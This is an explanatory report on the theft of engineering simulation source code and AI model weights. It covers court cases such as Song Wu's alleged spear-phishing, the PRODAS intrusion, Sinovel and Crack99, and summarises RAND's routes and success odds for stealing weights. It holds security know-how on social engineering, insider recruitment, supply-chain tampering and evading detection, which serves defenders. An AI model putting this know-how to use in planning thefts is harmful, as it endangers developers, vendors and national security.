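# Theft of engineering software source code and AI model weights by states and criminals, and what it means for AI-assisted development

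## What is stolen, who takes it and why it has value

Engineers use simulation programs to predict how a car body, an aircraft wing or a projectile will behave before anyone builds one. The companies and government laboratories that write these programs usually keep the inner workings secret, because a competitor or a foreign weapons designer who had them could skip years of work. AI developers now guard a comparable secret in their model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Both are stored in computer files, and a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months, or ever.

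The harm from a theft depends on which file was stolen and who has it. A firm that finds its source code abroad has lost much more than the sale it would lose to a pirated copy of its program, because programmers can use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to understand, change and rebuild it.

### How a simulation program works

A simulation starts with an input model, which the user writes. Ansys' *Getting Started* gives beginners a simple one for LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes, impacts and explosions. It models a block of aluminium that stands on a floor while pressure builds on its top face. The input is a plain text file that lists eight corner points, the single brick-shaped element between them, and the metal's density, stiffness (70 billion pascals) and a ratio that determines how far it bulges sideways under load. The pressure climbs from zero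 to 7 million pascals over one second, when the run ends. Dividing the final pressure by the stiffness gives one ten-thousandth, so a block one metre tall shortens by a tenth of a millimetre. LS-DYNA's result matches this hand calculation exactly.

A car crash model has too many elements to compute by hand. The first full-vehicle model, from 1986, had 3,439, and the models of 2005 had up to 1.5 million (Benson 2007, *The History of LS-DYNA*). The solver, the part of the program that computes the physics, takes the model through the crash in very short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every point of the mesh and moves the points accordingly. To handle contact, according to Ansys, it also searches repeatedly for places where one surface has passed into another and pushes the surfaces apart with a force proportional to the depth. One customer's model of about a million elements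 took 437,564 steps and ran on 128 processors for nearly five and a half hours.

The forces depend on what the object is made of. Steel bends and stays bent, rubber springs back, and glass shatters, so each needs its own formula, which engineers call a material model. Ansys (2025) counts more than 250 of them in LS-DYNA. The user supplies the values for these formulas, often from the company's own laboratory tests, and those values can be secret. d3VIEW's *Encryption comes to LS-DYNA v971* describes a feature that lets a company encrypt the material definitions in an input file and keeps them out of the program's text output. A customer's input model is therefore worth stealing in its own right, since it describes the customer's product in detail.

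The last component is the licence check. Before it runs, LS-DYNA must get permission from a licence server on the customer's network. According to Ansys' *Install a New Network License (Linux/Unix/Solaris)*, the customer sends the distributor an identifier for the server machine and the range of network addresses that may use it, and receives a licence file that works only there. If the server is a virtual machine, the identifier also covers the physical computer it runs on, which Ansys says is because of export regulations. Moving the virtual machine to other hardware voids the licence.

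### What the owner keeps back

Programmers write all of this as source code, in LS-DYNA's case largely in Fortran. A compiler translates it into an executable, the machine-readable form that customers receive. The executable lacks the programmers' comments and most of the meaningful names, so anyone who wants to alter a formula must first find it among a vast number of machine instructions. By shipping only the executable, the owner can sell use of the program without disclosing how it works.

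Paying customers can see a small part of the source code. According to LSTC's *User-Defined Materials*, notes from the program's original vendor, a customer who wants to add a material model downloads compiled code, one file of source code and a script that combines the two into a custom executable. Ansys says that users can also add their own friction rules, loads, elements and even an equation solver, and end up with something close to their own solver.

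A licensed user can already add a great deal to LS-DYNA without its source code. With the source code, a thief can also learn how the built-in parts work, find their weaknesses, and correct them or move them to different hardware. A buyer whom the vendor cuts off is left with a version that becomes outdated, but a thief with the source code and enough good engineers can keep developing the program without the vendor.

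### LS-DYNA from bombs to beer cans

The program began in 1976 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a nuclear-weapons laboratory in California. John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer there, wrote 5,000 lines of code called DYNA3D to analyse bombs dropped from the B-1 aircraft, according to LLNL's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024). Benson, who joined Hallquist in 1984 as the second developer, adds that the bomb was for release at low altitude and would hit the ground at about 40 metres a second. No three-dimensional software of the time could simulate that impact. The bomb project was cancelled, but the code survived.

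After a request from France for the source code, Livermore put DYNA3D into the public domain without restrictions in 1978. The 1979 version already had explosives in its library of materials. By 1988 the laboratory had sent out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs. Hallquist then left to found Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC), which developed the commercial LS-DYNA. Benson dates his departure to the start of 1989, while *How it all began*, from the program's German distributor DYNAmore, gives 1987 as the year the company started. After Hallquist left, Livermore stopped releasing new versions to the public. Today LLNL restricts ParaDyn, the version of DYNA3D for parallel computers, to laboratory staff and collaborators in the Department of Defense, according to its *Proprietary Software*.

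The basic method and an old but working program that uses it have been free to everyone since the 1970s, so a thief of the current source code would gain the several decades of work done since then.

Car makers became the best-known users of LS-DYNA. Benson reports that Ford crashed 150 Mondeo prototypes over five years, at about $250,000 each. On a conservative estimate, simulation could replace 30% of them, saving roughly ten cars, or $2.5 million, a year on that model alone. Jet-engine makers simulate bird strikes, brewers have designed cans with the code, and doctors in Dublin have worked with engineers to study concussion. Ansys also lists explosion and penetration among the applications. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that engineers also use LS-DYNA to model the high compression inside a nuclear warhead, which made the program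 a target for sabotage as well.

These users all run the same solver. A crumpling door and a collapsing metal shell are both solids under short, severe loading, and the simulations differ mostly in the input model, the material data and the options the user selects. An owner therefore can't easily separate the code into a harmless civilian part and a dangerous military one.

Ansys, a larger maker of simulation software, paid $779.9 million for LSTC, which then had about 100 employees (Ansys, 2019). Synopsys, best known for software for designing computer chips, announced on 17 July 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Ansys, which made it the ultimate owner of LS-DYNA (Synopsys, 2025). In December 2025 it forecast $2.9 billion of Ansys revenue for its 2026 financial year (Synopsys, 2025), and in March 2026 it launched the first set of products that combine the two companies' software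 (Synopsys, 2026).

These sums don't measure what the source code is worth to a thief. The price of LSTC also paid for its customers, its reputation and the people who understood the program, none of which a thief gets. The cost of development is a better but still rough guide to what theft saves. Across all its programs, Ansys spent $528.0 million on research and development in 2024 and had 2,500 people in product development.

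### Model weights

Developers produce model weights through training rather than writing them by hand. A developer chooses the model's structure, called its architecture, and fills it with numbers, the weights, that at first do nothing useful. In training, computers run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer in its study of how to protect them.

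RAND's figures show why a thief would prefer copying a model to training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimates that running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are old by the standards of the field, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which an expert might infer from them.

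Like source code, model weights can take years or a fortune to make and cost almost nothing to copy. But a thief needs less understanding to modify weights. To improve a stolen solver, an engineer must find the right routine, follow the mathematics and change it without breaking something else. Weights are numbers, with no text to follow, and even the developers understand only part of what they do. A thief who understands none of it can still run the model as it is, or change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost.

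Model weights, however, take up more space than source code. RAND put the largest models at terabytes and expected them to grow, and that size gives a defender some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out. The source code of a large program fits on a memory stick. A model's architecture is smaller still, and RAND points out that an engineer can memorize it.

Neither source code nor model weights can be made secret again once copies have been released. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies after that, just as nobody could have recalled the DYNA3D tapes.

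### Five acts that people call theft

News reports and company statements use the word "theft" for acts that leave the taker with very different things.

- Theft of source code gives the thief the readable text of a program, to study, change and rebuild.
- Use of a cracked executable, meaning a copy whose licence check someone has disabled, gives the user the program's results without payment and almost no insight into how it works.
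- Theft of weights gives the thief the AI model itself, to run and retrain out of the developer's sight.
- Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, and so copies some of its abilities without access to its weights.
- In a forbidden sale the owner itself supplies a genuine copy to a buyer, or for a use, that export control rules out.

The owner's position differs in each case. Ansys' *Release Notes* (2026) prohibit any use, copying or modification outside a written licence, so a cracked copy breaks the terms, but the source code may still be safe on the owner's servers. In a forbidden sale, the owner is the suspect, and security measures against intruders would not have prevented it. Distillation is the hardest to classify because the person doing it may have a paid account and may have broken only the terms of service.

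Finding a program in a weapons laboratory is weak evidence of how it got there. Zero Day cites the physicist David Albright, who says that academic publications show LS-DYNA in use in Iran in the mid-2000s. The users could have had a cracked copy, an unlawfully resold copy or a licence obtained under another name. Its use there doesn't show that anyone in Iran had the source code.

### Who takes it, and what they want

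The RAND study ranks attackers by ability and lists 38 distinct ways of attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes these attackers as ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with ample resources. An attacker's motive is at least as useful as their ability to an owner who wants to know which files are at risk and what will happen to them.

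A state's own intelligence or military service wants a capability, such as a better missile, a domestic industry that no longer depends on foreign suppliers, or an AI model that its rivals can't switch off. It has reason to prefer source code to an executable and can afford the engineers to use it. It also benefits from keeping the theft secret, since an owner who knows of it will change its defences and warn others. The absence of an announcement or ransom demand therefore doesn't show that nothing was stolen.

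Contractors who hack for a state want to be paid. Their client may share the long-term aim, but the contractors' income depends on delivering something the client will accept, which can favour bulk over careful selection. Some may also hope to sell whatever the client doesn't buy to someone else.

Unlike everyone else on the list, employees start inside the organisation. They may steal to get a better job with a competitor, build a new company around what they take, sell to a foreign buyer or get revenge. They may also know which files matter and how to use them, which an outsider has to work out. RAND's urgent recommendations include cutting the number of people with access to the weights and running programmes against insider threats.

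Criminals who sell engineering software deal mostly in cracked executables, because that is what most customers will pay for. Far more people want to run a crash simulation than to rewrite the solver. Source code has fewer buyers, though they may include a state.

Extortionists may have no interest in engineering. They want the owner to pay them not to release the stolen files, so the files' value to them depends on how much harm the owner fears from a release. Synopsys lists intellectual property theft and extortion as separate cyber risks in its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *SYNOPSYS INC 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), but a single break-in can lead to both. If the owner refuses to pay and the extortionists publish the files, a foreign intelligence service can download them without breaking in itself.

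## How engineering software has been stolen

Six cases cover the known ways of stealing engineering software, and the strength of the evidence varies widely. American courts have convicted a Chinese turbine maker and a Chinese software pirate. Charges against an engineer in China and two men in Iran remain unproven because the United States can't arrest them. F5, an American software company, has described a break-in but hasn't named the intruder. The only evidence for the last case, a theft from a Chinese supercomputing centre, is a seller's claim and some sample files.

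### Impersonation: Song Wu

A thief can get restricted source code simply by asking for it under someone else's name. Federal prosecutors in Atlanta allege that Song Wu, a Chinese engineer, did this for years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign*, he opened email accounts in the names of American researchers and engineers, then wrote to people who knew them and asked for programs he thought they had. This is spear phishing, in which the sender tailors a message to one target instead of sending the same message to thousands of people. Song's targets worked for NASA, the Air Force, the Navy, the Army, the Federal Aviation Administration, universities in six states and aerospace companies.

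*Chinese national accused by Feds of spear-phishing for NASA, military source code* (Lyons, 2024) describes one of the e-mails in the indictment, dated 28 April 2020. The writer told a researcher, whom prosecutors call Victim 2, that he had asked "Stephen" for the code of NASCART-GT, an airflow program, and had heard nothing back. "He must be too busy," he wrote, and asked Victim 2 to send it instead. According to *Multi-year spear-phishing campaign finally caught* (Tech Newsday, 2024), Song also wanted DAC, a NASA program for simulating very thin gases, and CBAero, which predicts the aerodynamics of aerospace vehicles.

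In a short message, the sender mentions a colleague both people know, explains why they are asking this recipient, and requests the sort of favour researchers routinely do for one another. The message has no attachment or link, so a mail filter that looks for malicious software would find nothing.

Some recipients sent Song what he asked for, but it is less clear how many did so and which programs he got. Lyons points out that the indictment doesn't list exactly what he obtained, so he is alleged to have sought NASCART-GT, DAC and CBAero but may not have received them. Malwarebytes' *Chinese engineer stole US military and NASA software for years* (2026) overstates the case by saying that dozens of researchers handed over the software. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which investigated the case, reports in *NASA Investigators Expose a Chinese National Phishing for Defense Software* that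 he targeted "dozens" of people, and says only that the trick worked "in some instances". Those who fell for it may have unknowingly broken export law.

Investigators uncovered the scheme after someone reported a Gmail account in the name of an established aerospace professor who often worked with NASA. That account led them to the others. NASA OIG says recipients could have noticed that Song asked for the same software several times and didn't explain why he needed it. It also lists common signs of export fraud, such as unusual payment or shipping methods and sudden changes in the terms of a deal. These help a sales department more than a researcher, who would be sharing the software as a favour rather than selling it.

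The 2020 e-mail suggests two more signs. If the sender has already asked a colleague without success, the request is worth checking with that colleague. If a professor writes from a private account when he has a university one, someone may be impersonating him. None of these signs is strong alone, because real researchers also write from Gmail, forget to give reasons and chase people who don't answer. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but Song's targets worked in many different organisations and each saw only the messages sent to them, so repeated requests for the same program could look like ordinary ones.

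A grand jury indicted Song in September 2024 on 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft, for conduct between January 2017 and December 2021. During those years he worked for the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned group that builds civil and military aircraft. Prosecutors say the software could help in developing tactical missiles, and the inspector general's office mentions co-conspirators it hasn't identified. But the charges are only for fraud and identity theft, and prosecutors don't say in their summary that AVIC told him to do it. His conduct would also fit that of an engineer who needed the tools for a project and had no lawful way to get them. He was still at large in April 2026, according to Malwarebytes.

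### Intrusion for resale: PRODAS

Arrow Tech Associates, a small engineering and software company in Burlington, Vermont, sells the Projectile Rocket Ordnance Design and Analysis System (PRODAS). Engineers use the program to work out the aerodynamics of projectiles, from bullets to GPS-guided artillery shells. It costs between $40,000 and $800,000, and the US Air Force, Army and Navy have contracts with the company, according to CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers heisted U.S. defense software for clients blocked by sanctions*. Because the US government classes the program as a defence article, Arrow Tech needs a State Department licence to send it abroad, which ruled out ordinary sales to Iran.

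To protect the program, Arrow Tech had customers download a locked copy from its website and open it with a code from a hardware key, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Iranians Charged with Hacking US Defense Technology Maker*. Prosecutors allege that the thieves got into Arrow Tech's systems, took over this process and redirected the download to machines they chose. According to CyberScoop, they then kept their access for several years and used it to collect newer versions.

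The regular updates mattered because a pirated copy normally goes out of date. The allegations mention the program and "other proprietary information" but not source code, so the buyers probably received a program they could run but not rebuild. With the updates, that may have been enough for them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company*, a businessman named Mohammed Saeed Ajily chose which programs to obtain, and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah broke into the companies that owned them or cracked copies of them. Ajily then sold the software through various firms to Iranian universities, military bodies and government agencies, and noted that the sales violated US sanctions. Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around 2007 and that Rezakhah broke into the Vermont company, Arrow Tech, in October 2012. The announcement doesn't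 accuse the Iranian state of directing the thefts.

A third man, Nima Golestaneh, was a student who rented servers in other countries so that the intruders could hide their location, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Computer Hacking of Vermont Company*. Turkish authorities arrested him in November 2013 and extradited him in February 2015, and later that year he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers. He later received a pardon in a prisoner swap with Iran, The Washington Times (2016) reported.

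His plea is the best evidence in the case. It supports the claim that someone used servers he had supplied to break into Arrow Tech in October 2012 and take the company's main product. It doesn't prove who the buyers were, or what Ajily and Rezakhah each did. A court unsealed the charges against those two in July 2017 and issued warrants for their arrest. The law presumes them innocent.

Neither announcement explains how Arrow Tech found out. The most likely evidence was in its own records, because every legitimate download should match a customer and a hardware key, and these downloads presumably matched neither.

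### A long stay in a development network: F5

The people who broke into F5 targeted the development environment for its main product, BIG-IP, which manages and secures traffic in and out of large organisations' networks. F5 doesn't make engineering software, but a company that develops a crash or airflow solver has the same kind of development environment.

F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025) reports that the US Department of Justice had requested the delay. The intruders reached F5's product development environment and a platform where its engineers keep their working knowledge. They took part of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and some configuration details for a small share of customers, according to Computer Weekly's *F5 admits nation-state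 actor stole BIG-IP source code*.

BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major nation-state breach* says that F5's security staff noticed suspicious activity in the development systems. By then the intruders had probably been there for a long time. F5 hasn't said when they first got in, but people briefed by the company told Bloomberg that it was in late 2023. According to their account, reproduced in Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), the intruders got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. These people spoke anonymously, but their account fits what F5's security chief wrote a week after the disclosure in the company's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025): "Our controls were uneven—strong in some places and not in others."

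The stolen list of flaws was the more urgent problem. Someone with source code has to search it for weaknesses, but the list described ones that F5's engineers had already found. Customers heard of the intrusion 67 days after F5 discovered it, and throughout that time the thieves knew about weaknesses that customers didn't. F5 then released fixes for 44 vulnerabilities at once. As of 22 October, it knew of no attack that had used the stolen information, and customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted more than 600,000 internet hosts behind BIG-IP equipment, so many customers may still have needed to update.

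F5 also checked whether the intruders had altered the source code or the systems that turn it into a finished product, which could have put malicious code in every customer's copy. It found no evidence of this, and neither did two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive.

F5 blames a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but doesn't name the country. The evidence pointing to China is indirect. According to people familiar with the matter, the intruders used malware called Brickstorm, which Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, connects with a suspected Chinese group that stays for long periods inside the networks of technology and legal-services companies (Claims Journal (2025)). Zscaler, a security vendor, says the group specialises in stealing technology companies' source code to find exploitable bugs in it. Zscaler also cites a Brickstorm guide that F5 sent its customers,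 but this adds little evidence, since F5 says that another company, CrowdStrike, wrote the guide and that it isn't specific to F5.

Much of this would apply to a company that makes simulation software. It too has source code, a build system and a database of known defects, and its engineers need access to all three every day. The defect database would help a thief in a different way, by showing where the solver gives wrong answers, which a foreign weapons designer would want to know before relying on it. The danger to customers applies only partly, because BIG-IP sits at the edge of a customer's network, where a flaw can let in an attacker from outside, while a crash simulation normally runs on machines well inside the network.

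### An employee: Sinovel and American Superconductor

The American company AMSC, then called American Superconductor, wrote software that ran inside wind turbines and regulated the flow of electricity to the grid. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. In 2011 Sinovel obtained the source code and decided it didn't need to pay AMSC.

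Sinovel stole AMSC's source code by recruiting an insider. Dejan Karabasevic ran the automation engineering department of an AMSC subsidiary in Klagenfurt, Austria. Two Sinovel managers, Su Liying and Zhao Haichun, persuaded him to join Sinovel and bring the code with him. On 7 March 2011, he secretly downloaded it from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Prosecutors proved this at an 11-day trial, and on 24 January 2018 the jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

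Someone changed the stolen source code, compiled it into a new executable and loaded that into Sinovel turbines, including several in Massachusetts. The indictment, as quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*, describes the code as "stolen and modified" and dates its use in a Charlestown turbine to 25 October 2011. A working, altered version was therefore running in the United States a little over seven months after the download. The thieves had an unusual advantage because they had hired the man who knew the code. AMSC has also accused Sinovel in Chinese courts of putting the code into more than 1,000 turbines, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*.

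Sinovel argued that nothing showed Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, and that AMSC had failed to protect it properly (WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018)). The jury didn't accept this, but any owner should expect to face the same defence. An engineer who is allowed to open files for his work can copy them with the same permissions, and the computer records both as normal use. The second argument also matters because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

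The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* reports the judge's finding that the theft cost AMSC more than $550 million. He fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the most he could impose, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss. By then AMSC had cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Su and Zhao were living in China, and Karabasevic in Serbia.

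The announcements leave out how AMSC discovered the copying, but they show that a senior engineer left to work for Sinovel, a customer, and that Sinovel stopped honouring its contracts. Sinovel blamed AMSC's performance, and such disputes are common, so AMSC could have seen the broken contracts as only a quarrel over quality. Combined with the engineer's departure, they should have led AMSC to ask what he had downloaded in his last weeks. The Massachusetts turbines later provided physical evidence, and the American firms that had built them helped the investigation.

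These cases often involve insiders. The US Justice and Commerce departments run a joint strike force to keep sensitive technology from hostile states. In three of the cases from its first year, prosecutors charged former employees of American companies with stealing confidential information and trying to take it to China, according to the Justice Department.

### A criminal market: Xiang Li and Crack99

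From 2008 to 2011, anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy professional engineering software from Xiang Li, who lived in Chengdu, China. His main website, Crack99, advertised cracked executables of more than 2,000 titles.

The fullest account of the trade in cracked software is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2013). Prosecutors wrote it to argue for a long sentence, so its larger claims warrant caution, but it draws on thousands of e-mails that agents seized. Criminals first got a genuine copy from a free trial, a website download, a leaked test version, a break-in, a dishonest employee or a foreign distributor. Loose associations of crackers, mostly in China and Russia, then disabled the controls and shared the results on web forums. Li, a middleman, found what a customer wanted, took payment, sent the files and helped with the installation.

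Help with installation was a large part of what Li sold. This kind of software is hard to install even when it's legal, so he and his customers exchanged more than 25,000 emails in a little over three years. Prosecutors say most of the software would have been useless to buyers without his help.

His prices had no connection with the vendors' prices:

| Program | Use | Retail value | Li's price |
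|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Tool Kit 8.0 | Simulating missile launches, flight paths and satellites | more than $150,000 | $1,000 |
| Satellite Tool Kit 9.2.1 | The same, updated | more than $240,000 | $2,000 |
| HyperSizer | Stress analysis of aircraft and spacecraft structures | about $50,000 | $200 |
| Quartus (three products) | Designing programmable chips | more than $10,000 | $340 |

Li was selling the updated Satellite Tool Kit within weeks of its official release. He also sold stolen software from Ansys, the simulation company that later bought the maker of LS-DYNA. Prosecutors counted 15 sales of HFSS, Ansys's program for simulating electromagnetic fields.

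In all, Li made over 700 sales to more than 400 customers in over 60 countries. In February 2010, one customer, in Syria, asked an American company for a quote on chip-design software worth about $24,000. The company replied that US law forbade the sale, and he then bought the program from Li for $185. A buyer under sanctions could not legally get a licence, so cracking the program's licence check also let him get around the export rules.

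Some of Li's best customers were American. Cosburn Wedderburn, an engineer at NASA, bought 12 programs worth over $1.2 million, loaded them onto a NASA network and used some for a private contract with the Chinese company Huawei. Wronald Best, the chief scientist of a Kentucky defence contractor, used Li's software to design parts for Patriot missiles and for the weather radar of the presidential helicopter. A court later sentenced Best to a year in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Strangers had altered the software to crack it and could have added malicious code, so each of these purchases could have let that code into a sensitive network.

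Prosecutors used list prices to value everything Li sold at more than $100 million. Most of that total comes from a sample of 144 sales, and 20 copies of one program, Catia, at $3.8 million each, account for 78% of the sample's value. Few of Li's customers would otherwise have paid full price. Investigators traced just over $60,000 in payments to Li, but they had no records from foreign payment companies. The vendors' loss lies somewhere between that $60,000 and the prosecutors' $100 million, and no one has calculated it.

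Li also offered undercover agents files that he could not have got from a free trial. For $3,000, he would sell them 20 gigabytes of internal files from an American software company that was cleared to hold classified information. Someone had copied the files from the company's internal file-transfer site. They included its licence-server software, training courses, three-dimensional models of military and civilian aircraft, data on the International Space Station and a list of every module the company had written. Prosecutors also listed the employees' music, which suggests that whoever took the files copied the whole site rather than selecting from it. The prosecutors' inventory does not include source code.

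Li did all this openly. By early 2009, software companies had found their products on his websites and demanded that he stop, but he deleted their messages. US investigators began work in December 2009 and made their first purchase from him the following month. They then posed as dealers who wanted to resell his goods in the United States and persuaded him to bring a delivery to Saipan, a Pacific island under US jurisdiction, where they arrested him on 7 June 2011. A judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy*, 2013). If he had stayed in Chengdu, he would probably be wanted but free, like Song.

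### An alleged theft from China

Chinese institutions hold valuable engineering data too. On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram from what it said was a huge collection of stolen research. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reports that experts believe the files came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies. The seller claims to have material from the aircraft maker COMAC, the National University of Defense Technology and AVIC, Song Wu's employer. TechRadar's *FlamingChina hacker claims to have stolen over 10 petabytes* reports an asking price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, payable in cryptocurrency.

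Experts who looked at the samples, which include missile schematics and documents marked secret, say they appear genuine. But BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History* reports that journalists haven't been able to verify the theft and the Chinese government hasn't acknowledged it.

The claimed size is the weakest part of the story. FlamingChina says it has more than 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. Experts who spoke to the alleged hacker say the data was taken over several months without anyone noticing (Egypt Independent). If that took six months, the thief would have had to move about 5 gigabits per second continuously and store the data on roughly 500 large hard disks. This is possible, because a supercomputing centre has fast connections and moves a lot of data, but it is still a lot to miss. FlamingChina is also trying to sell the data, and a real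 sample of a few hundred files would look the same whether it came from 10 petabytes or from a single laptop.

Even a much smaller theft would matter. Clients send such a centre their input models and get back results, so its storage may hold design data from hundreds of organisations. Some clients also install their own programs there and may leave source code behind, though nobody has shown that FlamingChina's files contain any. A client that guards its own network well still depends on the security of the machine it rents, and may learn of a breach only after others do.

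### Weak points and warning signs

| Route | Weak point | First warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation (Song Wu, charged) | Colleagues who send code to a familiar name | A Gmail account in a known professor's name |
| Intrusion for resale (PRODAS, one guilty plea, two men charged) | The licensed download | Not public; probably downloads that matched no customer |
| Long stay in a development network (F5, intruder unnamed) | Reportedly F5's own software, left exposed to the internet | Suspicious activity in development systems, probably more than 18 months after entry |
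| Employee (Sinovel, convicted) | A department head's everyday access | Not public; probably his move to a customer that then stopped honouring its contracts |
| Criminal market (Xiang Li, convicted) | Licence checks on copies the owner no longer controls | Open advertisements on a website |
| Shared supercomputer (Tianjin, unverified) | One system that holds many clients' work | Samples for sale on Telegram |

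These cases are a poor guide to how often each route succeeds, because they include only thefts that were discovered. Several were discovered only because the thieves needed customers. Li advertised, FlamingChina posted samples, and Sinovel put the code into turbines that other people could inspect. An intelligence service that copies a solver and gives it to its own weapons laboratory does none of these things. F5, which sells network security, is the only one of the six known to have caught an intruder by monitoring its own systems. The record therefore probably understates espionage relative to piracy.

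The record also leans heavily towards the United States. Four of the six cases come from American prosecutors, who bring and publish charges even when they have little hope of an arrest. Other governments may handle such cases quietly or never open them, and the only case here with victims outside the United States is Tianjin, which a seller made public. Thefts by American or allied intelligence services would hardly appear in such a record. Even in the United States, most investigations get little public attention. NASA OIG has opened more than 80 export-control cases in ten years, and very few of them are as well known as Song's.

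Public records of these thefts also appear years late. Song's alleged campaign began in 2017 and became public in 2024. The break-in at Arrow Tech was in 2012, and the charges against the two main suspects remained sealed until 2017. At that pace, court papers about thefts under way in 2026 will start to appear in the early 2030s.

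## How AI model weights and training methods can be taken

The public record of model weight leaks is much shorter than that of engineering software losses. RAND (2024) could name only one leading model, or perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly. In January 2024 a strong, unfamiliar model appeared on a public website. The head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

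Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their model weights to outsiders they trusted, and each leak seems to have come from one of those outsiders. No one has shown that either company was broken into.

RAND's list of leaks stops in early 2024. The main American accusations since then are that a Google engineer took documents about computer systems and that six Chinese AI companies collected models' answers. Neither involves weights. Thefts of weights may have gone unreported, though. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

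### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

With so few cases to learn from, RAND relied heavily on expert opinion. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and collected 38 methods that could help an attacker obtain model weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real computer systems. RAND included a few that lack public evidence because several experts vouched for them. It included others, mostly specific to AI, because most experts who commented on them considered them new but likely.

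The 38 routes fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacking the AI system itself, eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. For each route, experts estimated how likely five grades of attacker were to succeed. RAND defines the grades by how much an attacker can spend on one operation.

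| Grade | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but starts with access |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
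| 5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same grade because it judged that a developer must invest about as much to stop either. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can run more than 100 grade 4 operations a year, so such operations are less unusual than they may seem.

Four routes, each from a different category, show how the odds change with the attacker:

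| Route | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Less secure extra copies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Tampered outside code | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |

Social engineering means deceiving a person into handing over a password or granting access. Song Wu allegedly used similar deception to ask for source code directly. Social engineering requires so little equipment that RAND estimated even an amateur would have about a 50% chance of success.

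A developer may guard its main store of weights closely while a research team keeps a second copy, made for convenience, on a server with weaker protection. The leaks at Meta and Mistral involved a similar problem, but the extra copies were outside the companies.

AI developers also rely on outside software packages, many of them free. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of these packages, the developer's own staff may install it. A lone amateur would struggle to do this, but RAND thought a crime syndicate would probably succeed. RAND gave a syndicate and a standard state operation the same odds of successfully bribing an employee, which suggests that a state's technical strength adds little at this level.

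Each of these percentages is the chance that one step succeeds, meaning that it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several steps. If three independent steps each work 80% of the time, all three work only about half the time. RAND assumed an average technology company with basic protection, so a well-defended AI developer should do better. But an attacker who fails on one route can try another, and more than one attacker may be trying.

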